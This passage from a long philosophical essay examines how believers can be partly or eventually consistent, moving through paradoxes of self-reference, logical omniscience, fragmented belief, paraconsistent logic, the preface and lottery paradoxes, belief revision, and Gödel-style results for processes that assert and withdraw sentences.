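Schwarz conceded the gap. He still suspects a paradox but is not sure how best to develop it. He finds it odd that the formal statement does not even follow from a person's beliefs, and the commenter agreed that this was surprising. For the person who believes only that 0 = 0, however, this failure to follow is just Gödel's second theorem for PA. Without the extra assumption, Schwarz's argument does not establish that anyone who thinks "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" is inconsistent.

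### Possible repairs

Logicians who want to keep a belief predicate can restrict the sentences to which its axioms apply. Bolander reports that des Rivières and Levesque did this in 1988 by limiting the axioms to "regular" sentences, in which the predicate applies only to names of particular regular sentences and never to a variable. Under this restriction, Montague's and Thomason's assumptions are consistent. But regular sentences correspond to sentences of operator logic, so the axioms no longer cover "I have at least one false belief", the kind of sentence the predicate was meant to express.

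Bolander instead draws a graph with an arrow from each sentence to the sentences it refers to. A sentence is self-referential if the arrows lead from it back to itself, and the axioms can safely cover many sentences that are not self-referential. In the graph as Bolander first describes it, a general sentence refers to all its instances. Anna's sentence would then be on a loop whatever was on the blackboard, so the axioms would not cover it even on days when it was harmless.

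*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* keeps self-referential sentences and weakens introspection. It identifies four ingredients in the proof of Löb's theorem: a self-referential sentence, closure, positive introspection and necessitation. It then gives up both introspection axioms for belief but keeps consistency, closure and necessitation. In their place it offers a choice of two weaker axioms:

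- **Reasonable belief.** Whoever believes p does not believe that they don't know p.
- **Supported belief.** Whoever believes p does not know that they don't know p.

This blocks the proof of Löb's theorem but not the Knower paradox. Both versions keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and both let agents know every theorem. Besides these two principles, the six-line derivation of the paradox uses only G, a self-referential sentence of the kind the paper keeps.

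The axiom of reasonable belief also leads to a contradiction when the self-referential sentence mentions only belief. Since knowledge implies belief, anyone who believes that they don't believe p also believes that they don't know p. The axiom therefore implies that nobody is peculiar in Smullyan's sense, meaning that nobody believes p while also believing that they don't believe it. By necessitation, the agents believe that they are never peculiar. Given a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this", Smullyan's type 1* reasoner becomes peculiar if he believes he never will be. The same happens to these agents, which contradicts the axiom.

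None of the derivations in this section goes through in a weaker logic of belief that keeps closure, consistency and necessitation but drops introspection and the extra axiom. This logic also suits people like Páez's Mary, who believes that it is raining without having any belief about that belief. Knowledge is harder to repair, because we can't drop the principle that what is known is true. We would have to drop necessitation instead, and deny that a person can come to know G by going through its proof. Schwarz considers this the easiest way out of the Knower, and points out that Lucas's argument against mechanism relies on essentially the same assumption that is being denied here. But it is hard to explain why a competent person who follows a five-line proof from known premises would fail to know its conclusion.

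Schwarz thinks the principles that lead to contradiction are built into our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief, much as "A is true if and only if A" is built into our concept of truth. He therefore considers these concepts "subtly inconsistent". In his view, they do no harm in most contexts, but no serious philosophical argument can rest on them.

This would make anyone who accepts all those principles without exception inconsistent in a sense. But it is weak support for the claim that people cannot consistently believe in their own consistency, because that claim relies on the concept of belief that Schwarz considers defective.

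## How a believer can hold contradictions without believing everything

Most contradictions in people's beliefs don't involve self-reference. Suppose Omar's colleagues ask him whether he is free on Friday evening. He thinks of his office calendar, says yes, and agrees to take a client to dinner. His daughter's school play is the same evening, and when his wife mentions Friday, he thinks of the play and tells her he is busy. For several days he gives either answer, depending on where he is and who asks.

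Let p be "I am free on Friday evening". Omar believes p at the office and not-p at home. If his beliefs were closed under classical logic, he would also believe that the moon is square:

1. I am free on Friday evening. (office)
2. I am not free on Friday evening. (home)
3. I am free on Friday evening, or the moon is square. (line 1)
4. The moon is square. (lines 2 and 3)

Any other sentence could take the place of the one about the moon, so Omar would believe every sentence of his language. Nobody does.

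This is an especially bad case of *logical omniscience*, the problem that closure gives believers far more beliefs than anyone has. Reichgelt describes several others. On the possible-worlds account, people believe every tautology, however long. If they believe a sentence, they also believe every other sentence that is true in the same worlds. "It is raining outside" and "arithmetic is incomplete and it is raining outside" are true in the same worlds, so on this account anyone who believes it is raining also believes Gödel's first theorem. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, Parikh (2007) points out the absurd consequence that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic knows all its theorems.

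Many logicians reply that they are describing an ideal reasoner with unlimited time and memory. That seems fair for the theorems Omar is missing, since a better reasoner would know more of them. But the reply doesn't work for the belief that the moon is square, because Omar doesn't fall short of any ideal by not believing it.

Reichgelt also borrows the computer scientist Kurt Konolige's distinction between non-contradictory and consistent beliefs. A person's beliefs are *non-contradictory* if the person would never admit to believing an explicit contradiction. They may still be inconsistent, because an unnoticed contradiction may follow from them. Reichgelt thinks most people are in this position. Possible worlds cannot represent the difference between such beliefs and openly contradictory ones, since in both cases there is no world in which all the beliefs are true.

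### The cost of checking

Even a careful person who looks for hidden contradictions may not get rid of them all. The philosopher W. V. Quine described a belief system as a web in which changing one belief means re-evaluating others. Cherniak (1983) notes that, on a natural reading, Quine was predicting that people make the changes needed to keep the whole system consistent. Cherniak treats this as an idealization.

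The simplest test of consistency is a truth table. It has one row for each way the basic sentences could be true or false, and a set of beliefs is consistent if at least one row makes them all true. A table for n basic sentences has 2ⁿ rows, so ten sentences need 1,024. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) imagines an ideal computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for 20 billion years, his estimate of the age of the universe.

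Light takes about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds to cross a proton 10⁻¹³ centimetres wide, so a computer that checks one row in that time checks about 3 × 10²³ rows a second. In twenty billion years, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, it could check 1.9 × 10⁴¹ rows. It could therefore finish a table for 137 basic sentences, which has 1.7 × 10⁴¹ rows, but not one for 138, which has 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Using the current estimate of the universe's age, 13.8 billion years, lowers the limit by only one sentence, because each added sentence doubles the table.

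Cherniak describes the 138 items as logically independent propositions. They must be the basic sentences out of which someone builds beliefs, because beliefs that were independent of each other would automatically be consistent and there would be nothing to test. For comparison, Cherniak roughly estimates that an adult mind contains 2.3 million cognitive elements, most of them memories of particular events.

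The calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only one very slow method. A computer testing a consistent set can stop at the first row that makes every belief true, and better algorithms skip most of the rows. In 3-SAT, a version of the problem, every belief has the form "A or B or C", where each part is a basic sentence or its negation. Algorithms known well before 2026 can solve it in about 1.307ⁿ steps for n basic sentences, ignoring smaller factors. For 138 basic sentences that is roughly 10¹⁶ steps, which a large computer can manage. *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, remarks that people now rarely run into a problem of this kind that they can't solve unless they go looking for one.

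Still, no known method is guaranteed to be fast in every case. Testing propositional consistency is *NP-complete*, which means that one can quickly verify a proposed solution (here, a row that makes all the beliefs true), and that every other problem whose solutions one can quickly verify translates into this one. Whether a fast method also exists for finding the solutions is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Working out what follows from one's beliefs is no easier, because a sentence follows from them exactly when adding its negation makes them inconsistent. Davis and Morgenstern cite the corresponding hardness result, that propositional consequence is co-NP-complete, as a reason why closure is unrealistic even for very simple languages.

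Until October 2026, many researchers also assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI then refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every such c, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a separate refutation, followed immediately. Neither result makes it easier for anybody to check their beliefs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and a mind with 2.3 million elements is far smaller than that.

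All this concerns beliefs built with "not", "and" and "or". For beliefs with "all" and "some", Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no general method can decide what follows. Cherniak points out that the usual idealizations of rationality require an agent to decide exactly that. So we cannot expect people to have removed every inconsistency from their beliefs, and a realistic logic has to describe someone who hasn't.

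### Beliefs that nobody has worked out

One approach separates what a person actively believes from what follows from it. Hector Levesque, whose 1984 logic Reichgelt reviews, calls a belief *explicit* if the person would say yes when asked about it, and *implicit* if it would be true if the world were exactly as the person believes. Closure applies only to implicit belief. An accountant who has never multiplied 137 by 46 may implicitly believe that the answer is 6,302 without explicitly believing it.

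Fagin and Halpern developed this idea into several logics in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985). In their logic of awareness, people explicitly believe a sentence if they implicitly believe it and are aware of it. This works well for people who lack a concept. Someone who has never heard of prime numbers has no explicit beliefs about them, whatever their beliefs imply.

It does not work well for Omar, who explicitly believes both p and not-p and therefore implicitly believes both. Implicit belief is closed under logical consequence, so he implicitly believes everything, including that the moon is square. He has the concepts "moon" and "square", so he is aware of that sentence and therefore believes it explicitly too. We can avoid this by letting "aware of" mean "has worked out", but then we have to decide for ourselves which sentences Omar has worked out, and the logic explains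 nothing about him.

Konolige's model, which Reichgelt also reviews, limits the rules of inference instead. A believer has a base set of sentences and some rules, and believes whatever follows from the set by those rules. The rules may be incomplete, and the base set may be inconsistent. If Omar's base set contains p and not-p but he has no rule that leads from "A" to "A or B", he never gets to line 3 of the argument about the moon. Reichgelt objects that this only replaces closure with closure under weaker rules, which people with limited time cannot manage either. Konolige answered by counting the steps in each derivation and ignoring conclusions that take too many steps.

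That describes the accountant well. But the argument about the moon has only two steps, and Omar could easily follow it. If somebody showed it to him, he would check his calendar rather than conclude that the moon is square. So something other than a shortage of rules or time keeps him from believing everything.

According to Reichgelt's summary, Fagin and Halpern give four reasons why people are not logically omniscient. People may lack a concept, the resources, or a rule, or they may fail to put together conclusions they reached in different contexts. Reichgelt's example of the last is someone who denies in an academic debate that they have racial prejudices but acts on them in everyday life. Omar also fails to put together conclusions from different contexts.

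### Separate frames of mind

Fagin and Halpern's logic of *local reasoning* handles such cases by treating a person as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs. Formally, the believer has several sets of possible worlds instead of one. Each set, called a *frame of mind*, contains at least one world. Bp now means that in at least one frame, p is true at every world.

Omar believes p because his office frame contains only worlds where he is free on Friday, and he believes not-p because his home frame contains only worlds where he is not. He does not believe "p and not-p", since every frame contains at least one world and "p and not-p" is true in none. In Fagin and Halpern's notation, Bp and B¬p can be true together, but B(p ∧ ¬p) cannot be true. In the argument about the moon, lines 1 and 3 belong to the office frame and line 2 belongs to the home frame. Omar doesn't believe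 line 4 because it depends on lines from both frames.

The model has to drop axiom K, which lets a believer combine p with "if p, then q" to conclude q. In logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, so at home, where Omar believes he is not free on Friday, he also believes "if I am free on Friday, the moon is square". At the office he believes that he is free. With K, he would combine these beliefs and conclude that the moon is square. The model still defines implicit belief, by pooling the frames and keeping only the worlds that belong to all of them. No world belongs to all of Omar's frames, so he still implicitly believes everything. This seems to describe correctly what would happen if he pooled all his information and refused to give any of it up.

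Philosophers had reached a similar view in a different way. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalls having believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. His explanation is that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments. One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different fragments in different situations, and the three beliefs were never active together. When he put them together, he changed his mind about the directions.

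Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), also holds that a person can be in several belief states at once, each guiding some of their actions. This explains Omar's behaviour better than a single list of beliefs. He books a restaurant because of his office state and puts the tickets on the fridge because of his home state. Stalnaker also uses the idea to explain how we can learn from deduction even though a conclusion contains no information beyond the premises. If the premises are in separate states, deduction brings them together.

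In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak gives a reason to expect fragments in any mind with a large memory. He argues that people notice a contradiction only when both beliefs are active at the same time, and that searching all of memory before each decision would take far too long. Dividing memory into compartments and searching only a few is sensible, even though it lets some contradictions survive. On this view, Omar's mistake about Friday is partly a result of the limited search that lets him answer quickly.

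Fragmentation explains contradictions much better than it explains ignorance, because each frame is still closed. At the office Omar believes everything that follows from his office beliefs, and in every frame he believes every tautology, because tautologies are true in all worlds. Adding frames therefore can't explain how someone fails to believe a long tautology. Stalnaker replies that such a person does not know what the sentence means, which is plausible for some obscure formulas but less so for a mathematician who understands a conjecture and can't prove it.

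Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom's *The Logic of Inconsistency* (1979) uses the same structure without the psychology. It combines two ordinary worlds into one inconsistent world, where a sentence is true if it is true in at least one of the two. Suppose p is "Omar is free on Friday", and we combine a world where he is free with one where he is busy. Then p and not-p are both true, but "p and not-p" is false because it is false in each original world. The logic of such worlds is *non-adjunctive*, meaning that A and B as separate premises do not entail the single sentence "A and B".

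Line 3 is fine because everything that follows from one premise in classical logic still follows here. Line 4 fails because it needs two premises, one from each world. The same restriction blocks many good arguments, including the step from p and "if p, then q" to q when the premises come from different worlds. It also does not help someone who believes a contradiction as a single sentence, because "p and not-p" is one premise and every sentence still follows from it.

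### Contradictions within a single frame

A logic is *paraconsistent* if a sentence and its negation do not together imply every sentence. Non-adjunctive logic is one example. The philosopher Graham Priest defends another, in which even the single sentence "p and not-p" does not imply every sentence. In Priest's logic a sentence can be true, false or both. If p is both, so is not-p, and so is "p and not-p".

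Suppose that "I am free on Friday evening" is both true and false, and "the moon is square" is only false. Then lines 1, 2 and 3 of Omar's argument are all at least true, but line 4 is not. The step to line 4 usually works because the truth of not-p rules out p, which leaves the other half of "p or the moon is square". Here p and not-p are both true, so the other half need not be.

Priest has a stronger reason than Omar's case for wanting such a logic, since he holds in *In Contradiction* that some contradictions are true. His best-known example is the Liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". We can use the logic without agreeing with him, because to describe Omar's beliefs we only have to say that he is both free and busy in the world as he takes it to be, not that there could be such a world. Levesque's logic does this for explicit belief. It replaces worlds with *situations*, which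 may support a sentence, its negation, neither or both. Reichgelt finds this puzzling, because Levesque introduces a situation as part of a possible world, and no part of a possible world could contain a contradiction. Fagin and Halpern object that Levesque's believers are still too clever, since they explicitly believe every tautology, however long, if they are aware of the basic sentences in it.

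Paraconsistent logic also loses an inference that people use all the time. If my keys are in my coat or in the car, and they are not in my coat, I conclude that they are in the car. This has the same form as the step to line 4, so it is not valid in Priest's logic. He argues that because contradictions are improbable, we may use the inference by default and withdraw the conclusion if a contradiction turns up.

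Diderik Batens's *adaptive logics* formalize a policy like this by applying the classical rules except where the premises prove contradictory. Batens suggested that people reason from inconsistent theories in this way. Horsten and Welch (2007) cast some doubt on that by showing that, even in propositional adaptive logic, the final consequences of a set of premises are too complicated for any machine to list. People may still reason by default without ever finding out the final consequences, but then the logic's definition of consequence describes something that no one reaches.

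Separate frames seem to be the better model for Omar, because he never accepts "I am both free and busy on Friday" and would think it absurd. The paraconsistent model suits someone who recognizes a contradiction and decides to keep both sides, such as Priest with the Liar, or a physicist who keeps using two theories despite knowing that they conflict.

### The preface and the lottery

Omar will change his mind as soon as he notices the clash. But in two well-known puzzles, someone notices that their beliefs are inconsistent and still seems right to keep them.

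D. C. Makinson described the paradox of the preface in 1965. An author has checked every claim in a book and believes each one. The author also knows that earlier careful books all turned out to contain mistakes, and so writes in the preface that this one surely does too. The claims in the book and the statement in the preface cannot all be true.

Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.999. The probability that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the probability that at least one is false is about 0.63. If the claims were not independent, the probability that all are true could be as high as 0.999, as it would be if they were either all true or all false.

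These numbers do not quite give an example of rational inconsistency, though they are often offered as one. If the author believes only what has a probability of at least 0.999, a probability of 0.63 is not enough for believing the statement in the preface. The author's beliefs already fail to be closed under conjunction, because the author believes each of the 1,000 claims but shouldn't believe their conjunction, which is probably false. An outright inconsistency at this standard requires a longer book. With 6,905 independent claims, the probability of at least one mistake passes 0.999, and the author has as much reason to believe the statement in the preface as any single claim in the book.

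The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg presented in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961), does not assume independence. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If that is enough for belief, I should believe that ticket 1 will lose, ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 1,000. I am also certain that one of them will win. These 1,001 beliefs are inconsistent. I know that exactly one of my beliefs about the tickets is false, though not which one, whereas the book in the preface paradox may happen to contain no mistakes.

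Both puzzles combine three principles:

- It is rational to believe whatever is probable enough.
- If it is rational to believe A and rational to believe B, it is rational to believe "A and B".
- It is never rational to believe a contradiction.

Kyburg gave up the second. His believer accepts all 1,001 sentences about the lottery but never combines them into a single belief, much as in Rescher and Brandom's logic. Unlike Omar, this believer knows that combining them would produce a contradiction.

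### Whether rational beliefs must be consistent

In *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), David Christensen holds that logic governs degrees of confidence, by requiring them to obey the laws of probability. He takes the preface paradox to show that logic does not govern all-or-nothing belief directly. The author's confidence of 0.999 in each claim and 0.37 in the whole book obeys the laws of probability, so the author makes no mistake, even if we describe them more crudely as having inconsistent beliefs.

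Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, in *Accuracy, Coherence, and Evidence* (2015), replace consistency with a weaker requirement. Roughly, people should not hold a set of beliefs if some other set would be more accurate whatever the facts are. For example, if a true belief scores 1, a false belief scores −1.5, and having no belief scores 0, then somebody who believes both p and not-p scores −0.5 whether or not p is true, and would always score higher by believing neither.

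Each claim in the 1,000-claim book has an expected score of 0.999 − 0.0015, which is close to 1. The statement in the preface has an expected score of 0.63 − 0.55, which is small but positive. Dropping any of the 1,001 beliefs would lower the expected total, so no other set of beliefs can do better in every case. At least one of the writer's beliefs must be false, but the writer cannot improve on them with the available evidence. This seems to me the most persuasive part of the case against a consistency norm, because it explains why Omar's contradiction is a fault and the writer's is not.

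Defenders of consistency usually deny that high probability is enough for belief. Sharon Ryan, in *The Epistemic Virtues of Consistency* (1996), argues that when we have good reason to think that one of a group of competing claims is false, we are not justified in believing any of them. On this view, I should believe only that my lottery ticket will very probably lose. Many people find that natural for lotteries, where it sounds wrong to say "I know I won't win" before the draw. It is harder to accept for the preface paradox. A historian who has good evidence for each of 6,905 claims, and good evidence that long books contain mistakes, would have to stop believing either that long books contain mistakes or a great many of the claims.

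Hannes Leitgeb, in *The Stability of Belief* (2017), keeps both consistency and closure by requiring that a belief's probability be stable. It must stay above one half when the believer learns anything compatible with what he or she already believes. "Ticket 1 will lose" is not stable, because its probability would drop from 0.999 to 0.5 if I learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2. For the preface paradox, Leitgeb suggests that the author is really committed only to the vast majority of the claims. That commitment is safe, since the probability that at least 995 of the 1,000 claims are true is over 0.999. But then an author who seems to assert every sentence in the book does not strictly believe all of it.

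Mark Kaplan raises a different worry in *Decision Theory as Philosophy* (1996). We often criticize people by deriving a contradiction from what they say, but if inconsistent beliefs can be rational, it is unclear why they should have to give anything up. The laws of probability give a fairly good answer. If three beliefs are jointly inconsistent, at least one of them has a probability of no more than two thirds, so anybody who is very confident of all three has made a mistake. With 1,000 inconsistent beliefs, the limit is 0.999. Deriving a contradiction is therefore a strong criticism when it takes only a few beliefs, but hardly a criticism at all when it takes thousands. Defenders of consistency can still say that being highly confident of a claim is not the same as having settled on believing it, and part of the dispute is about which of these "belief" means.

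### What "partly consistent" can mean

Several of these models give the phrase "partly consistent" an exact meaning, and the meanings differ.

In local reasoning, a believer is consistent within each frame of mind but not across them. In KD45, believing both p and not-p amounts to believing ⊥, but with separate frames Omar believes both without believing ⊥. One can measure how fragmented a person's beliefs are by the smallest number of consistent frames needed to hold them all. For Omar's beliefs about Friday, that number is two.

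Someone who believes every claim with a probability of at least 0.999 can have inconsistent beliefs overall, but any 999 of those beliefs are consistent with each other. Each belief has at most a 0.001 chance of being false, so the chance that at least one of the 999 is false is at most 0.999. That leaves at least a 0.001 chance that all 999 are true, which would be impossible if they contradicted each other.

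Priest's logic lets us list the sentences that are both true and false according to the believer. Omar would be inconsistent about Friday evening and consistent about everything else. Konolige's model gives a fourth meaning of consistency: a person's own rules never lead to an explicit contradiction, even though classical logic would. This fits people with hidden inconsistencies, but not Omar, who holds both beliefs outright. Adding awareness provides no similar meaning, because a person with contradictory explicit beliefs ends up believing every sentence they are aware of.

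None of these definitions uses Gödel's theorems, and none needs arithmetic, code numbers or a sentence that refers to itself. Fragmentation also blocks a step in Smullyan's proof that a type 4 reasoner cannot safely believe in his own consistency. The proof relies on the principle that anyone who believes both Bp and ¬Bp believes ⊥, which is false of a person who holds the two beliefs in separate frames.

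In local reasoning, every believer correctly believes "I do not believe ⊥", and no contradiction results. This self-trust is much weaker than what Smullyan's reasoner wanted. Omar can have it, and be right, while still expecting to be in two places on Friday.

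## Consistency reached only in the long run

Sooner or later Omar will notice that he has promised Friday evening to two people and drop one of his conflicting beliefs about it. Under Smullyan's definition, he is still inconsistent, because the definition counts every belief a reasoner ever holds. A theory of people who correct themselves needs a standard of consistency that allows temporary contradictions.

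### Revision without contradiction

The best-known theory of belief change is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences closed under logical consequence. Its postulates concern *revision*, the change in this set when the person accepts a new sentence p. The success postulate requires the revised set to contain p, and the consistency postulate requires it to be consistent unless p is itself contradictory.

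Suppose the traveller who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia reads that the capital lies inland. He has to drop his belief that the capital lies on the coast. He also has to drop either "Sydney is the capital" or "Sydney lies on the coast", since together they contradict what he has read. The postulates don't determine which, but because he has swum at Sydney, he will probably decide that it isn't the capital.

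In the AGM theory of belief revision, a person's beliefs are consistent at every moment, though beliefs held at different times may contradict each other. Real people fall short of this, because they would have to spot every contradiction as soon as they accepted a new belief. If their beliefs include arithmetic, no machine could do this in every case.

In 1893 Gottlob Frege published a system for deriving arithmetic from logic. One of its axioms was contradictory, given the rest of his logic, but he didn't learn this until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. AGM's consistency postulate does not cover new beliefs that are contradictory in themselves, and its success postulate requires Frege to accept the axiom. Since AGM also requires people to believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and every sentence follows from a contradiction, Frege would have had to believe every sentence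 for nine years.

AGM also has trouble with beliefs about one's own beliefs. Suppose someone tells Omar, "The play is on Friday, but you don't believe it." This may be true and is not a contradiction, so AGM requires Omar to accept it and be consistent. But it has the form of Moore's puzzle, so he can't do both if he is aware of his own beliefs. The postulates work best when limited to beliefs about other things, which excludes the kind of sentence that trapped Smullyan's reasoner.

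### Asserting and withdrawing

Frege's case requires a model of a believer who can be inconsistent for years and then recover. Hilary Putnam provided the main idea in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965). He considered a machine that answers yes-or-no questions and may change each answer any finite number of times. The last answer to each question counts, although an observer may never know that it was the last.

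Jeroslow (1975), in *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories*, applied this idea to formal systems that gain and lose axioms over time. The changes are mechanical, so a machine can work out whether the system accepts a given sentence at a given time. A sentence is *settled* if the system always accepts it from some time on. (Logicians usually call such sentences "stable", a term unrelated to Smullyan's stable reasoners.) A sentence is *recurring* if the system accepts it at infinitely many times. If someone adopted an axiom every spring and dropped it every autumn, for ever, their belief in it would be recurring but not settled. The system *converges* if every recurring sentence is settled.

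Savelyev (2020) used the same approach in *Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems* to define a kind of consistency "intended to reflect the actual consistency property of human beings". A process produces an endless sequence of outputs, each of which asserts or withdraws a sentence. A sentence is settled if some output asserts it and no later output withdraws it. The process is *stably consistent* if its settled sentences are consistent with each other, whatever else it asserted.

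For example, suppose a process takes up equations one by one and immediately asserts that each has no solution in positive whole numbers. Meanwhile it tries out larger and larger numbers, and if it finds a solution, it withdraws the assertion. Part of its output might be:

| Output | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assert | x² = 2y² has no solution | New equation |
| Assert | x² = 2y² + 1 has no solution | New equation |
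| Withdraw | x² = 2y² + 1 has no solution | x = 3, y = 2 is a solution |
| Assert | x² = 61y² + 1 has no solution | New equation |
| Withdraw | x² = 61y² + 1 has no solution | x = 1,766,319,049, y = 226,153,980 is a solution |

Only the first sentence is settled. It amounts to the fact that the square root of 2 is irrational. Before the third output, the process's assertions were inconsistent with arithmetic because they included one that arithmetic refutes. Its settled sentences are all true and therefore consistent. But an observer who had followed the search through the first billion values of x could not have told from the record that the sentence about the first equation would remain and the sentence about the last would be refuted.

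If the process takes up every equation, its settled sentences identify exactly the equations that have no solution. No machine can list these equations. A machine can list the equations that do have solutions by searching for the solutions. If another machine could list the rest, we could run both and wait for any given equation to appear on one of the lists. That would decide whether the equation has a solution, but in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no machine can decide this for every equation.

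Gödel's first theorem assumes that a machine could list a system's theorems, so it does not apply directly to settled output.

### What remains of Gödel's theorems

Suppose the process also asserts every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA). By Matiyasevich's work, Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, can be translated into the statement that a certain equation has no solution. The process asserts this and, if PA is consistent, never withdraws it. The same goes for ZFC and any other consistent system whose axioms a machine can recognize. So a believer can settle on the truth about the consistency of all these systems without a proof, just by guessing and correcting mistakes.

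It cannot do the same for its own settled output. Let □A mean that A follows from sentences that the process never withdraws. The three derivability conditions then hold:

- **D1.** Suppose A follows from some settled sentences. If the process were ever going to withdraw one of them after a certain step, a search through the later steps would reveal it. "The process never withdraws them after that step" is therefore another sentence that it asserts and never has to withdraw. So □A follows from the settled output as well.
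- **D2.** As in Schwarz's argument, we can pool the sentences that A → C and A follow from.
- **D3.** PA can carry out the argument for D1.

By the second incompleteness theorem, the statement that no contradiction follows from the settled output does not follow from that output. The statement is still true, because all the settled sentences are true. Refuting it would require both finding a contradiction and showing that the process will never withdraw the sentences involved.

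D1 is a strong condition because it requires a believer who settles on something to settle also on the belief that this will never change. Other processes that withdraw sentences need not satisfy it, and some escape the first theorem. Salehi and Seraji (2015), in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories*, describe how to complete a consistent theory by going through all sentences in order. The procedure adds each sentence that is consistent with what the theory has accepted so far, and otherwise adds its negation. No machine can always carry out this consistency check, but a process can assume that each sentence is consistent and reverse the choice if it finds a contradiction. It reverses its choice about each sentence only finitely often, and its settled output is consistent and complete.

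If the theory contains PA, this output also contains false sentences. Salehi and Seraji cite a theorem of Jeroslow's which implies that the output must omit some true sentence of the form "this equation has no solution". Because the output is complete, it contains the false sentence "this equation has a solution" instead. The process never refutes that sentence by trying numbers, because a solution could always be larger than the numbers tried so far.

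The beliefs the process settles on also depend on the order of the sentences. If ¬Con(PA) comes first, the process accepts it. PA with this extra axiom is the consistent system N from earlier, so the process never finds a contradiction. It is stably consistent while permanently believing that PA is inconsistent.

A stronger requirement, *1-consistency*, rules this out. It is ω-consistency limited to properties that a machine can check number by number, so a 1-consistent system never proves that an equation has a solution while refuting every candidate. *2-consistency* extends the requirement to properties that begin with "for every number". Salehi and Seraji prove that if the settled output contains basic arithmetic and is 1-consistent, it leaves some sentence undecided, so incompleteness holds again.

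In *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, Savelyev (2022) constructs a true sentence from the process. According to the paper, settled output that contains PA does not prove this sentence if the output is 1-consistent, and does not disprove it if the output is also 2-consistent. The paper also gives an analogue of Gödel's second theorem.

The 2022 paper replaced the one from 2020, but Savelyev then withdrew it because of gaps in its framework. Savelyev's *Incompleteness Theorems via Turing Category* (2024) makes a new attempt using category theory, without the derivability conditions or the diagonal lemma. Even if this attempt also failed, Salehi and Seraji's separate proof would still show that 1-consistent settled output is incomplete.

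### Does mathematics settle down?

Savelyev applies the theorems to the arithmetical sentences in humanity's mathematical output, continued into an infinite future. Savelyev assumes that the settled part of this output, H, contains PA. If the physical processes behind H are computable, then H is the settled output of a mechanical process, even if no machine can list it. This gives a version of Gödel's disjunction about minds and machines: either H does not come from such a process, or it is not 1-consistent, or it fails to prove a certain true sentence of arithmetic.

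H would at least be consistent if mathematicians eventually found every contradiction among the sentences they keep asserting, and each time withdrew at least one of the sentences responsible. A contradiction in H would come from finitely many sentences, none of which is withdrawn after some date. But mathematicians would later find the contradiction and withdraw one of them, so those sentences can't all belong to H.

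This is the best case for saying that a fallible mind can be consistent in the long run. The mind can be inconsistent at any particular time, as long as people eventually find every contradiction. But even then they could settle on a consistent falsehood, as the process that accepted ¬Con(PA) did.

Savelyev also assumes that human knowledge converges. The history of mathematics offers some support for this. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976. Mathematicians asserted the theorem, withdrew it and asserted it again, and they have not withdrawn it since.

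Other corrections have been slow even after someone pointed out the mistake. Vladimir Voevodsky recalled in a 2014 essay that he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in 1989, and that Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that it could not be true. Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until 2013. Unlike that theorem, which had a famous author and a published objection, a mistake in a paper that nobody uses could stand forever, and would then belong to H.

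Mathematicians may never settle some questions, such as whether to adopt a new axiom of set theory. Opinion could swing back and forth indefinitely, because no counterexample will decide the matter as one can for a false claim about all numbers. Savelyev's definition leaves out sentences on which opinion never settles. H therefore exists even if mathematics does not converge, but it may then be a poor description of what mathematicians believe.

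The assumption of an infinite future is a more serious problem. If mathematics stops one day, every sentence still accepted then counts as settled, including mistakes that nobody had time to find. Humanity's output would then be a finite list, which a machine could print. No finite record can show what would have happened if people had gone on forever, so the assumption of convergence seems to be more an idealization than a testable claim.

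### Degrees of belief about one's own beliefs

A process that withdraws its mistakes fully accepts each one until it withdraws it. People who expect to correct themselves can instead hold their beliefs with less than certainty, which also changes how self-referential sentences affect those beliefs.

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues considered a language that can describe the probabilities a reasoner gives to its own sentences. They proposed a *reflection principle*. For every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

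If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

In words, if the reasoner's probability for A lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. They proved that for any consistent theory, some coherent assignment of probabilities gives the theory probability 1 and satisfies this principle.

Suppose Anna satisfies it and finds a new sentence on the blackboard: "Anna's probability for this sentence is below one half."

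- If her probability is below one half, she is certain that it is. That is what the sentence states, so she is certain of the sentence, and her probability is 1.
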